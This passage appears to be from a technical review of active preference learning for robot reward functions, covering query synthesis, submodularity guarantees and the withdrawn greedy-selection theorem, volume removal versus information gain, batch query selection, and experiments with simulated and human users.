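This replaces a search over hundreds of thousands of pairs with one eigenvector and a one-dimensional search. With $S$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the computation grows as $S d^2$, compared with $N S d$ for scoring a pool of $N$ pairs. The resulting pair may not be the best one, because the method first fixes the midpoint to maximise the robot's uncertainty and then minimises the person's. Optimising both together might find a slightly better compromise. The method also relies on the Gaussian assumption, which suits a belief with a single peak.

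The first test of Info-Synth used artificial items in four dimensions and five simulated users, who each answered 100 queries. Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random pairs or an earlier synthesis method, Gauss Search. Its lead over Gauss Search was clear at a noise level of 0.1 but almost vanished at 0.001. The authors concede that the comparison is a little unfair, because Gauss Search was not designed for their response model.

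Their robotic test tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot that follows a curved path. The unknown point consists of the logarithms of three gains, which set how strongly the robot corrects errors along the path, across it and in its heading. Suppose the belief has variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 along the three axes. The total is 1, so the rough solution puts the two options one unit either side of the mean along the first axis. The options then differ only in the first gain, by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

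To answer a query, the program simulated the robot with both settings, and an automated judge compared how far each run strayed from the path, choosing with some randomness when the errors were similar. Info-Synth ended with the lowest tracking error in every experiment, although selecting queries from a pool by information gain matched it in some. No person answered any of these queries. The judge used a measurable standard, but the argument for preference queries is that people notice qualities they cannot easily measure, such as whether a path looks jittery.

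A fixed collection of items usually doesn't contain the ideal pair, so the method keeps the fraction of stored pairs closest to it and computes the full information gain only for those. One version measures closeness by how quickly information gain falls off in each direction. A second version, which needs less computation, measures how far the pair departs from the ideal midpoint, direction and distance. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, using the recorded choices of three raters, the second version predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time per query, though it needed somewhat more answers when the filter kept the fewest pairs.

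Gain tuning suits Info-Synth because any three positive gains make a valid option. The simulator turns them into a trajectory, so the program never has to optimise control inputs. Info-Synth is harder to use for learning the weights of a passenger's reward function. The best pair would be two combinations of speed and room, and the program would still have to find steering and acceleration inputs that produce them, which might be impossible for the car.

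## What the mathematics guarantees

A plan for ten questions is a tree with one first question, two possible second questions (one for each answer to the first), four possible third questions and so on, for a total of 1,023 questions to choose. With a pool of 500,000 pairs, there are about $10^{5830}$ such plans. A clever search could skip most of them, but would probably still leave too many to check. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) consider $n$ hypotheses and tests that never give a wrong result. They point out that even then, it is NP-hard to find a plan whose expected cost is at most $f(n)$ times the minimum, if $f(n)$ grows more slowly than $\log n$.

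This is why robots choose greedily, and the mathematical question is how much they lose by it.

### Diminishing returns

Greedy choice works well when returns diminish. Suppose someone is placing sensors in a building. A new sensor adds at least as much coverage to the first three as it would add to those three plus twenty others. A function $f$ that scores sets of items is submodular if this always holds. For any set $A$ inside a larger set $B$, and any item $e$ outside both,

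$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B)$$

If adding an item also never lowers $f$, then picking the best next item $k$ times achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the value of the best set of $k$ items. Nemhauser and others proved this in 1978. At any stage, adding all $k$ items of the best set would close the gap to that set's value. Because returns diminish, at least one of those items must close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the best next item closes at least as much. Each round therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ rounds at most $(1 - 1/k)^k < 1/e$ of the original gap remains.

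That result covers lists fixed in advance, whereas a robot hears each answer before it chooses the next query. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended it to choices of this kind. Let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected benefit of choosing $e$ after observations $\psi$. The objective is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \;\geq\; \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and possibly more. The condition must hold for every possible run of answers, including the unlikely ones. In plain words, nothing the robot could hear may make a remaining question more valuable.

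If the objective has this property and no query has a negative expected benefit, then a greedy robot that asks $\ell$ questions achieves on average at least $1 - e^{-\ell/k}$ of what the best adaptive plan achieves with $k$. This bound is the same 63% when $\ell = k$ and 95% when $\ell = 3k$. A weaker bound holds when the optimiser doesn't find the best query, which matters for synthesised queries. If every chosen query has at least half the best available score, the bound for $\ell = k$ is 39%.

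Without the property, no efficient algorithm can in general guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best plan's value. Golovin and Krause prove this under standard assumptions about computation, using treasure hunts in which a group of items jointly encodes a hidden location.

### Why information gain lacks the property

In this example, there are eight equally likely weight vectors and the passenger never errs. In query 1, a passenger with weight vector 1 or 2 would pick the first trajectory, and a passenger with any of the other six would pick the second. In query 2, only a passenger with weight vector 1 would pick the first trajectory. The table shows the value of query 2 before and after the car asks query 1.

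| Expected effect of query 2 | Asked first | After the rarer answer to query 1 | After the commoner answer | Average after query 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 0.544 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of the original probability removed | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.031 |

Asking query 2 first splits the eight weight vectors into one and seven, which gives 0.544 bits. If query 1 is asked first and gets its rarer answer, only weight vectors 1 and 2 remain, and query 2 then gives a full bit by determining which of them is true. Because an answer can increase the information expected from a later query, information gain is not adaptive submodular. Averaged over both answers to query 1, however, the information from query 2 falls to 0.25 bits. Ordinary submodularity requires only that this average not rise, and information gain meets that requirement as long as the answers are independent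 of each other given the weights.

The second row of the table shows how much of the *original* probability the same query eliminates. After the rarer answer, only a quarter of that probability remains, so query 2 can remove at most a piece of that quarter. Golovin and Krause prove that the amount eliminated is adaptive submodular. Information gain differs because it rescales the remaining probability, so halving a small remainder counts as a full bit, just as halving the whole does.

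Noise produces the same effect without any special set of hypotheses, and the effect will occur for any learner that can receive an unexpected answer. Suppose the car assigns 95% probability to its passenger being the hurried one from the earlier table. Query B, which the two passengers usually answer in opposite ways, is then worth 0.167 bits. An unexpected answer returns the belief to 50–50, which makes a similar query worth 0.714 bits.

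A small practical drawback of information gain is that it can't safely use a shortcut that works for adaptive submodular scores. With those scores, a program can keep each candidate's old score as an upper limit and skip any candidate whose limit is below the current best. Golovin and Krause found that this made selection between 4 and 40 times faster on two sensor problems. With information gain, the old score of 0.544 would have made the program skip a query now worth 1 bit.

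### How the guarantee was withdrawn

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues gave a bound on the number of iterations volume removal needs to converge. The bound relies on adaptive submodularity and applies to the volume removed before rescaling. Under the exact choice formula, ten queries that each offer two identical options together remove 99.9% of the unscaled belief but teach the robot nothing. A robot that asked only those ten queries would easily meet a guarantee of removing at least 63% of the volume that the best plan removes.

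*Asking Easy Questions*, a 2019 conference paper by Bıyık and colleagues, gave a theorem for information gain that looked just as strong. Given a finite set of queries and no sampling error, the greedy sequence would be at least $1 - \epsilon$ times as informative as the optimal one after $\log(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions. To come within 5% of the optimum, a robot would need about three times as many questions. The three-sentence proof applies the 1978 result on the grounds that mutual information is monotone and submodular, but that result compares fixed lists of questions, while the robot in the paper chooses each question based on earlier answers.

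In the journal version, published in January 2022, Bıyık and colleagues drop the theorem. They state that information gain has no guarantee because it is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". They also concede that the bound for volume removal reveals little about learning, since the volume is unnormalised. Neither score therefore has a general guarantee of how quickly a robot learns from a person who sometimes errs.

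The original theorem still holds for a robot that commits to its whole list of questions before hearing any answer, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose a passenger's preferred merging speed is one of 1,000 equally likely values, and each question asks, without error, whether it lies above some threshold. Ten thresholds fixed in advance divide the range into eleven parts, which gives at most 3.5 bits. Ten adaptive questions can halve the range each time and identify the speed, which gives almost 10 bits. The fixed-list theorem guarantees only 63% of the first figure, or 2.2 bits, although greedy information gain would find the halving questions here.

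The withdrawal removes a guarantee about the whole session. Each query still has the highest expected information of any candidate when the robot asks it, apart from sampling error. Greedy selection may still perform well over a session, even without the proof.

### Cases where greedy selection is provably good

When a person never errs, the two-option query with the highest information gain is the one that splits the belief most evenly, which also gives it the highest volume removal. Golovin and colleagues note that the two rules are therefore equivalent and that, with a suitable adjustment to the starting probabilities, they need on average at most on the order of $\log n$ times as many queries as the best plan. Information gain thus chooses the same queries as a score that has the adaptive property, even though it lacks that property itself in the eight-hypothesis example.

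Greedy selection is also optimal under some noise models. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) assumes that a person has a true answer to every question, fixed by linear preference weights, and that noise corrupts the answer independently of those weights. For instance, one answer in ten might be wrong, whatever the question. Each answer can then carry at most $1 - h(0.1) = 0.531$ bits, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. A query that splits the belief in half reaches this limit. If the robot can construct options freely, it can find such a query in every round, so greedy selection always gains the maximum and planning ahead cannot improve on it. Singling out one of 1,000 candidates requires ten bits, which would take at least 19 answers at this error rate.

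The proof assumes that a person errs at the same rate on every question. It doesn't carry over to the Bradley-Terry formula, where the error rate depends on the difference in reward, and hence on the weights. The constant rate simplifies the proof but is rather unrealistic, because it makes a passenger as likely to confuse a good trajectory with a dreadful one as to confuse two that are nearly equal.

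Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, cover a broader range of noise. They prove that greedy information gain is near-optimal if the noisy observations meet a separability condition, which roughly means that different true outcomes remain distinguishable despite the noise. They also give examples where separability is too small and the greedy rule fails to choose informative tests. A pool of queries between nearly tied options is presumably closer to these examples than a pool of clear contrasts.

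Another difficulty arises when the goal is to learn what the robot should do rather than the exact weights, as in *A Generalized Acquisition Function* by Ellis and colleagues. Golovin and colleagues describe $n$ equally likely hypotheses, all but the last of which belong to one class, and tests that each check a single hypothesis. Checking the last hypothesis settles the class immediately, but a rule designed to identify the hypothesis scores all the tests equally and may need $n/2$ of them on average.

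Choosing the question that gives the most information about the class can also perform badly, in some instances requiring on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many questions as the optimal strategy. This happens because some questions are informative only in combination. Suppose the right route depends on whether a passenger gives the same answer to two questions. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, either answer alone provides no information about the route, so a greedy robot may never ask the first question. Golovin and colleagues propose a score that instead counts the pairs of hypotheses from different classes that an answer separates, weighted by their probability, and prove that it is adaptive submodular.

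### How many comparisons are necessary

Canal and colleagues offer some of the few explicit counts, for the related problem of locating a person's ideal point in $d$ dimensions. They measure progress by the posterior volume, the determinant of the belief's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and count the questions until $|\Sigma|^{1/d}$, the typical variance per direction, falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$. However a program selects its queries, the expected number is at least

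$$\frac{d}{2} \log_2 \frac{1}{2\pi e\,\varepsilon}$$

which is of order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the ideal point lies in a cube with sides of length 1, and the aim is a typical standard deviation of 0.01, this comes to at least 18.4 comparisons in four dimensions and 69 in fifteen. Random selection is subject to the same floor.

The upper bound applies to a scheme they call equiprobable, max-variance. It chooses a pair for which the learner gives both answers a probability of one half, with the dividing plane at right angles to the direction in which the belief is widest. Info-Synth, described earlier, follows much the same recipe. The expected number of comparisons is at most of order

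$$d \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d^2}{\varepsilon\,k_{\min}^2} \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $k_{\min}$ is the least reliability of the person's answers to any query in the session. As the answers become perfectly reliable, the second term vanishes and the scheme matches the floor up to a constant factor. With noisy answers the gap can be enormous. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the first term and multiplies the second by 200. Canal and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from their lower bound, which has no penalty for noise, although noise ought to slow every method.

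Both bounds assume that the ideal point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the cube. The upper bound also assumes logistic noise, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and complete freedom to construct items. It limits the volume of the belief, but a small volume does not ensure a small error. In two dimensions, variances of 0.01 and 0.01 give the same volume as 0.08 and 0.00125, but the second belief has about four times the mean squared error. Comparing two trajectories divides the space of reward weights by a plane through the origin, while comparing two items can place the plane anywhere. The lower bound therefore still applies to reward weights, but the scheme behind the upper bound may require a plane that no pair of trajectories can provide.

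Researchers have more recently tried to account for how hard a particular problem is. Zhao and Jun (2026) observe in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* that most earlier guarantees for active preference learning describe the worst case. Given a fixed set of language-model response pairs, they want a learner that, with high probability, predicts the preferred response correctly in every pair. Classical experimental designs reduce the widest uncertainty first, which can waste labels. A pair needs no more attention if the whole uncertainty range for its reward difference is above zero, however wide that range is, but even a narrow range that includes zero leaves the preferred response unclear. Zhao and Jun's design therefore divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its true reward difference and focuses on the largest ratio.

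The researchers describe the resulting guarantee on the number of labels as the first for this problem that depends on the instance. It applies only to their design, so it doesn't cover information gain. Halving the reward difference of the hardest pair roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The bound depends on the true rewards, so nobody can calculate it before collecting the answers.

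### When to stop asking

Ordinary submodularity is still useful for deciding when a session should end. Bıyık and colleagues present the rule described earlier, to stop when no query's information gain covers its cost $c(Q)$, as the optimal stopping condition. Consider any list of $k$ further queries. Because answers have diminishing returns on average, the list provides no more information than the sum of what each query would provide if the robot asked it now:

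$$I(w; q_1, \ldots, q_k) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c(Q_j) \;\leq\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl[I(w; q_j) - c(Q_j)\bigr] \;\leq\; k \max_{Q} \bigl[I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q)\bigr]$$

If the maximum is negative, every such list would lower the expected total. Otherwise, asking the best query does not lower it, so the robot has no reason to stop.

The first inequality holds for a list of queries fixed in advance, but an adaptive robot can use each answer to decide whether continuing is worthwhile. Suppose the two queries from the eight-hypothesis example are the only ones available and each costs 0.83 bits. Query 1 is worth 0.811 bits and query 2 is worth 0.544, so the best difference is −0.019 and the rule ends the session. If the robot instead asked query 1, then asked query 2 only after the rarer answer, it would gain $0.811 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.061$ bits at an expected cost of $1.25 \times 0.83 = 1.038$, a net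 gain of 0.024. The rule is therefore not strictly optimal for an adaptive robot, although the loss in this example is tiny.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a similar rule for volume removal would be hard to devise. One reason is that two identical trajectories always score 0.5, however much the robot has already learned, so the best available score never falls. Even for information gain, someone has to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of a person's time.

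### Demonstrations before queries

Bıyık and colleagues also prove a theorem about order. If a robot will receive a demonstration $D$ as well as answers to active queries, it should collect the demonstration first. For a single query, the proof is two applications of the chain rule for information with one inequality between them. Let $q^*$ be the answer to the query that the robot would choose after the demonstration, and $\tilde q$ the answer to the one it would choose before:

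$$I(w; D, q^*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \;\geq\; I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde q \mid D) = I(w; \tilde q, D)$$

The robot chooses the query actively and can adapt it to the demonstration, but it receives the demonstration passively and cannot adapt it to the answers. The inequality holds because $q^*$ is the answer to the most informative query given $D$.

In the eight-hypothesis example, suppose a demonstration reveals whether the passenger is one of the first two. A robot that queries first will choose query 1, and the demonstration then repeats what the robot has just learned, so it gains 0.811 bits in total. A robot that sees the demonstration first can ask query 2 when it is useful, and gains an average of 1.061 bits in total.

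With several queries, the proof assumes that the same inequality holds between two whole greedy sequences. This isn't guaranteed, because a sequence of individually best queries need not be the best sequence. The theorem also assumes that the demonstration's content is the same in either order, which might be false if watching the robot's options changes what a person demonstrates. Still, the reasoning is sensible, and the same order did better in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations. They extend the principle to any passive source of information but leave open the best order for several active sources.

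### What the theorems leave out

The guarantees compare a robot with the best possible plan, or with a lower bound that no method can beat. They don't measure how many answers active selection saves over random queries for a particular robot and person, which is usually what a designer wants to know. That saving depends on the mix of queries that random selection draws from. With queries A to D from the earlier table, the best query provides 0.714 bits and a random one provides 0.208 on average, a ratio of 3.4 for the first question. If nine pairs out of ten resembled B and the tenth resembled A, the ratio would be only 1.1.

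The ratio also depends on how reliably the person answers. For the original four queries, raising the rationality coefficient $\beta$ from 5 to 50 makes B and C each yield nearly one bit, and the ratio falls to 2. To calculate such a ratio, a designer must know the pool, the starting belief and the person's reliability. Even then, the first question's ratio does not determine the saving over a whole session, which has to be measured by experiment.

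## Experiments with simulated users

The easiest way to measure how many answers active selection saves is to have a program answer the queries. The experimenter draws a weight vector at random and hides it from the learner. For each query the learner chooses, the program computes the true reward of both trajectories and picks one, usually at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner updates its belief, and the experimenter records how well that belief aligns with the hidden weights. Averaging over many hidden vectors produces a curve of alignment against number of answers for each selection method. If one method reaches an alignment of 0.9 after 15 answers and another after 45, the first needs a third as much data to reach that level.

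### How often the program errs

The experimenter also chooses how reliable the simulated user is, and this choice can make the saving very large or modest. Suppose the reward has two features and the user never errs. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the unknown is a point on a circle, and each answer rules out everything on one side of a line through the centre. An active learner can halve the remaining arc with each answer, which leaves $360°/2^k$ after $k$ answers, or 0.35° after ten. If the lines fall at random, the remaining arc averages $360°/(n+1)$ after $n$ answers, so a random learner would need 1,023 answers to match the active learner's ten.

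Bradley-Terry noise rules out a gap that keeps growing like this. How sharply an answer separates neighbouring weight vectors is given by its Fisher information, which for this formula (with $\beta = 1$) is

$$p\,(1 - p)\,\psi\psi^{\top}$$

where $\psi$ is the difference between the two trajectories' features and $p$ is the probability that the person picks the first. The factor $p(1-p)$ never exceeds one quarter, and a real car's features have limits, so each answer adds at most a fixed amount of information. In the long run the error in the weights can shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving it takes about four times as many answers for an active learner, just as it does for a random one. What active selection saves is then a constant ratio, which depends on how much better the best available pairs are than the average pair.

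Published simulations differ widely in how often the simulated user errs. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh used a user who never errs for five of their six tasks. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues gave every feature unit variance and every true weight vector a length of 1. If the features are roughly bell-shaped and uncorrelated, a user with those settings picks the worse trajectory in about 27% of random pairs. A data saving measured in one of these experiments may therefore not hold in the other.

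### Active queries against random ones

The 2017 driving simulation by Sadigh and colleagues compared active synthesis with a method that did not choose its queries actively and another that did not synthesise them. Active synthesis converged to the true reward faster than either. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) reports the same result. The first comparison tests whether choosing queries helps at all, and the second tests whether constructing new trajectories helps further. Both come from a single driving domain and use volume removal as the score.

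A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh ran a broader test. Their first task was an artificial linear system whose control inputs are themselves the features, so any combination of features is possible and the optimiser does not have to account for dynamics. Over ten runs with a noisy simulated user, learning was fastest when queries were synthesised one at a time by volume removal, slower when they were chosen from a pool in batches of ten, and slowest when they were random.

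The other five tasks, which had real dynamics, were driving, landing a spacecraft, getting an underpowered car up a hill, swimming, and tossing an object at baskets. Synthesising one query at a time did poorly on the spacecraft and tossing tasks, where the batch methods overtook it. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the optimiser stopped at poor local solutions, a problem that sampling a large pool avoids. The advantage of synthesis in the 2017 experiment therefore seems to depend on the optimiser finding good trajectories, and it may not extend beyond driving.

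Random queries also did badly on these tasks. Bıyık and Sadigh attribute this to redundancy, since more and more random queries cover what has already been learned as the belief narrows. The batch methods beat random selection even when compared by computing time. This comparison understates their advantage, because a simulated user answers instantly, while a person has to watch both trajectories for every query.

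### Information gain against volume removal

By 2019, researchers were asking which active score to use. Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on a linear system, the driving simulator, the tosser and a simulated Fetch, a mobile robot whose arm had to reach a target among obstacles. They drew 100 true weight vectors, with directions chosen uniformly at random. Both methods chose queries from the large random pool described earlier.

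Information gain led to significantly faster learning than volume removal on all four tasks, with and without an "About Equal" button. As expected, the button helped volume removal considerably, because it stops two identical trajectories from being the best possible query.

Searching a pool of half a million pairs could have made this comparison unfair to volume removal, because such a search is good at finding near-ties. Volume removal's objective is highest for a useless query that compares two identical trajectories, and some of its earlier success came from optimisers that missed this maximum. Bıyık and colleagues therefore repeated the test with continuous optimisation on every task except Fetch, and information gain again performed better. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) later replaced volume removal with information gain for batch selection in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions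 from Human Preferences*.

In the 2019 experiment, simulated users also picked the trajectory with the lower reward significantly less often when queries were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen by volume removal. The difference was greatest early in the session, when an error is harmful because the learner has few other answers to outweigh it.

The 2019 results include random querying only here, as a baseline for wrong answers, and information gain did only slightly better. Random pairs were therefore nearly as easy for a user to answer as the pairs that information gain selected, while volume removal's queries were harder than random ones. Easier questions might explain much of information gain's lead over volume removal, but they can explain little of any lead over random selection. Any such lead would have to come from asking about what is still uncertain about the reward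 function. The experiment shows which active score is better but doesn't measure how many answers the better one saves over passive collection.

Bıyık and colleagues also studied why the "About Equal" button helps. It reduces wrong answers, because users no longer have to guess when the options are close, and the response itself might also be informative. To separate the two effects, they compared a version that learned from these responses with one that discarded them and removed the query from the pool. Learning from them gave better results on driving, tossing and Fetch, and made very little difference on the linear system. A learner should therefore treat "About Equal" responses as evidence about the weights.

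### What a demonstration is worth

DemPref uses demonstrations to narrow the belief about the reward, then refines that belief with active queries. To measure the benefit of starting with demonstrations, Bıyık and colleagues used hand-tuned weights as the true reward and had a planner generate demonstrations that maximised it. A simulated user then answered queries synthesised by volume removal. They ran each condition eight times.

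| Task | Queries needed without a demonstration to match one demonstration and 10 queries | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | Better only during the first 10 queries |
| Lunar lander | 35 | Better |
| Fetch arm | 20 | Worse, though still better than none |

One demonstration replaced roughly 10 to 25 answers. The article describes runs of 25 queries, which is too few to show that a learner needed 30 or 35, so either some runs were longer or those two figures are extrapolations. Queries were selected actively in every condition, so the saving is due to the demonstration and not to active selection. A learner using information gain, a stronger score than volume removal, might have needed fewer than 20 to 35 queries without a demonstration, in which case the demonstration would have saved fewer queries.

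Bıyık and colleagues attribute the Fetch result to low-quality demonstrations, since good ones are much harder to produce for the arm. Several poor demonstrations make the learner confident in the wrong weights, and the queries then have to undo the damage. The formula for the starting belief may have contributed:

$$b_0(w) \propto P(w)\,\exp\Bigl(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{i} \Phi(\xi_i)\Bigr)$$

Here $\Phi(\xi_i)$ is the feature vector of demonstration $i$, and $\beta_D$ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. A full Boltzmann model would also divide by a sum over all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated, which depends on $w$. Without this sum, the belief favors whatever features the demonstration has, even if every possible trajectory has them. For example, any demonstration on an empty road leaves plenty of room, so the car would infer that its passenger cares about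 room. Three similar demonstrations would triple the exponent and strengthen this mistaken inference.

Bıyık and colleagues also used simulation to choose the amounts of data for the keyboard study in the same article. They compared five demonstrations with one demonstration plus 15 queries because the two brought a simulated agent about equally close to the true reward. Human participants did not find the resulting robots equally good. Many participants struggled to steer the arm, whereas a planner produced the simulated demonstrations.

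### Order and stopping

Two further simulations tested the theory from the previous section. The theorem about order implies that demonstrations should come before queries. To check this, Bıyık and colleagues simulated users with 100 random reward functions and collected one demonstration and 15 query responses from each, testing both orders. They also ran a version with no demonstration. Each demonstration was the trajectory in the pool with the highest true reward for that user.

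Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but only slightly, and the difference was smallest on Fetch. Leaving out the demonstration lowered alignment much more, especially in the first few queries. The test used only one demonstration because more would have raised both curves and made the difference between them very small. A designer therefore has good reason to collect a demonstration, but doesn't need to worry much if it comes late.

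The stopping rule ends a session when no remaining query is expected to provide more information than it costs, so the rule requires a value for the cost. Bıyık and colleagues chose this value using 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the first point at which three successive alignment scores were within 0.02 of each other, and noted the cost that would have ended the session there. They then applied the average of these costs to 100 new users. The rule ended sessions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest, both with a constant cost and with one that favours easily interpreted queries.

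This procedure needs the true weights to calculate the alignment score. A designer could calibrate the cost on simulated users and then apply it to people, but if people answer less consistently than the simulation assumes, the session will end too early. The success measure has a similar limitation. The learner's own model calculates the information, so the test shows only that the rule works well by that model's estimates.

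### Ten queries at a time

A learner that asks one question at a time keeps the person waiting while it resamples its belief and searches for the next query. Each query also depends on the previous answer, so several people with similar preferences cannot answer in parallel. Choosing queries in batches, as described earlier, eases both problems.

Choosing questions in advance yields less information than choosing them adaptively. In the previous section's merging-speed example, ten adaptive questions yielded almost 10 bits, while ten thresholds fixed in advance yielded at most 3.5. Taking the ten questions with the highest individual scores is worse still, because they all lie near the middle of the range and together yield little more than one bit.

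A good batch therefore has to be diverse as well as informative. The ideal method would compute the joint information gain of every possible batch, but there are about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten queries from a shortlist of 200, and each calculation would involve 1,024 combinations of answers. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh instead tried four approximations, three of which also measure how far apart two queries' feature differences $\psi$ lie:

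- Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores and ignores similarity.
- Medoid selection groups the shortlist into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but first discards every query in the interior of the shortlist, so that the chosen ones lie further apart.
- Successive elimination is the method described earlier, which prunes near-duplicates from the shortlist.

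On the linear system, greedy selection was the worst of the four batch methods and successive elimination was the best on average. It was significantly better than greedy and medoid selection, but not clearly better than boundary medoids. The significance tests pooled ten runs at nine points along each curve. Points on the same curve are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate. On the driving, lander and swimmer tasks, the batch methods were hard to tell apart.

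The 2024 paper adds a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. Leaving aside its tuning exponents, the method builds a matrix from each query's information gain $g_i$ and the similarity of each pair:

$$L_{ij} = g_i\, s_{ij}\, g_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score of a batch is the determinant of the rows and columns that belong to its queries. For two queries this is $g_1^2\, g_2^2\, (1 - s_{12}^2)$, which rises with the information in each query and falls to zero as they become identical. Finding the best batch exactly is NP-hard, so the program adds one query at a time. Suppose it has already chosen one query and has two candidates for the next. Candidate A is worth 0.58 bits and has a similarity of 0.95 to the chosen query, so adding it would multiply the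 determinant by 0.033. Candidate B is worth 0.40 bits and has a similarity of 0.10, so adding it would multiply the determinant by 0.158. The program picks B because its lower similarity outweighs its lower information.

Biyik and colleagues report that this method learned better in their simulations than the four simpler ones, but a designer must set the similarity scale $\sigma$ and the balance between information and diversity. They measured held-out log-likelihood as well as alignment because later research had exposed weaknesses in the alignment score.

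The similarity measure in both papers places $\psi$ and $-\psi$ far apart, even though they represent the same question with the two trajectories swapped. In a pool of random pairs, nearly opposite values of $\psi$ are about as common as nearly identical ones, so a batch chosen for diversity can still contain redundant questions. Measuring the distance to whichever of $\psi$ and $-\psi$ is closer would fix this.

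Batching cut the time per query to a few seconds on every task, but its theoretical guarantee is weak. A learner with batches of ten may need 30 times as many queries as the best adaptive plan to come within 5% of the volume that plan removes. This bound is very pessimistic because the proof assumes that nine queries in every batch remove no volume.

Whether batching is worthwhile depends on how long people take to answer. In the merging-speed example, three well-spread batches, or 30 answers, identify the same speed as ten answers to queries chosen one at a time. In the driving simulator, each query takes 79 seconds when chosen singly and 5.5 seconds when chosen in batches, so the passenger would wait about 3 minutes in total with batches instead of 13. If each answer takes another 20 seconds, the whole session lasts about 13 minutes instead of 17, but the passenger answers three times as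 many questions. Batching should require fewer extra answers when the answers are noisy, because repeating a similar question then helps to average out errors. Bıyık and Sadigh also suggest starting with small batches, since the first few answers change the belief most.

### When the learner knows how the user answers

In most of these experiments, the same choice model is used to generate the answers, interpret them and select the queries. The count of wrong answers shows the effect of this most clearly. Information gain favors queries that the model predicts people will answer confidently, and the simulated user answers according to that model, so fewer errors are almost guaranteed. The result confirms that the software implements the model as intended, but a separate test is needed to show whether people find the same questions easy.

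A wrong choice model could also hurt active selection more than random selection. In query B, the two trajectories differ widely in speed and room. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that either of the two possible passengers will answer as expected 95% of the time, so the query should provide 0.714 bits of information. If real passengers find the trajectories hard to compare and answer as expected only 70% of the time, the query provides at most 0.119 bits. The learner still assigns 95% probability to its conclusion after one answer, but is wrong 30% of the time. An active learner selects queries for which its model predicts reliable answers, so it will repeatedly choose those whose reliability the model overestimates. Random selection would include fewer of these queries.

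Two of the simulations depart mildly from the matched design. In the first, which covers Bıyık and Sadigh's five dynamic tasks, the simulated user made no errors, but the learner still treated the answers as noisy. The batch methods worked despite this mismatch, but it was fairly harmless because the user was more reliable than the learner's model assumed.

The second experiment concerns the smallest difference that a user can perceive, which determines how often they press "About Equal". Bıyık and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated users a different threshold between 0 and 2 and had the learner infer it along with the weights. Knowing the threshold in advance helped, but even without it, the learner learned faster with the button than from forced choices. It still had the correct formula for how users respond, except for the value of the threshold. Neither experiment includes users who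 are less reliable than the learner assumes or who err in a different pattern. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the user model limits their approach.

The simulated user's reward is also a weighted sum of exactly the features that the learner knows, which may not be true of a person's reward. Sadigh notes that the true reward might not be linear in the chosen features, or might depend on one that the designers left out, and that the learner may then never converge to it. To see how much such an error could matter, Sadigh let a simulated human driver's true reward differ from the learned one by up to a fixed amount and searched for the most dangerous behaviour this allowed. A difference of 0.025 was enough to violate the safety requirement at an intersection, compared with 0.11 in a lane change. From 100 comparisons by a person, Sadigh estimated a plausible bound of 0.1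 on the error, which is just below the lane-change threshold but four times the intersection threshold.

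## Studies with human participants

Only studies with real people can test whether the questions that a choice model predicts to be easy are easy to answer. People also lose track of what the robot is trying to learn, and they dislike waiting. Because participants' true reward weights are unknown, researchers rely on ratings, on predictions of held-out answers, or on preferences that they instruct participants to adopt. To test whether query selection reduces the number of answers needed, a study must also have the same people answer randomly drawn pairs.

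### Information gain against volume removal

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues used human participants to repeat their comparison of information gain and volume removal. Fifteen participants used the driving and tossing simulators, and twelve worked with a physical Fetch robot. To make their later answers more consistent, each participant first ranked the features, which were described in plain language. Each then answered 30 queries, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each query.

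After each query, participants rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information-gain queries easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not distinguish, while information gain produced few. This difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) but not for the Fetch arm.

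The ease ratings are valuable because they could have contradicted the choice model, which on average correctly predicted which questions people would find easy. The theorem about identical options gives reason to expect the indistinguishable pairs. As in the simulations, though, searching a large pool may have put volume removal at a disadvantage.

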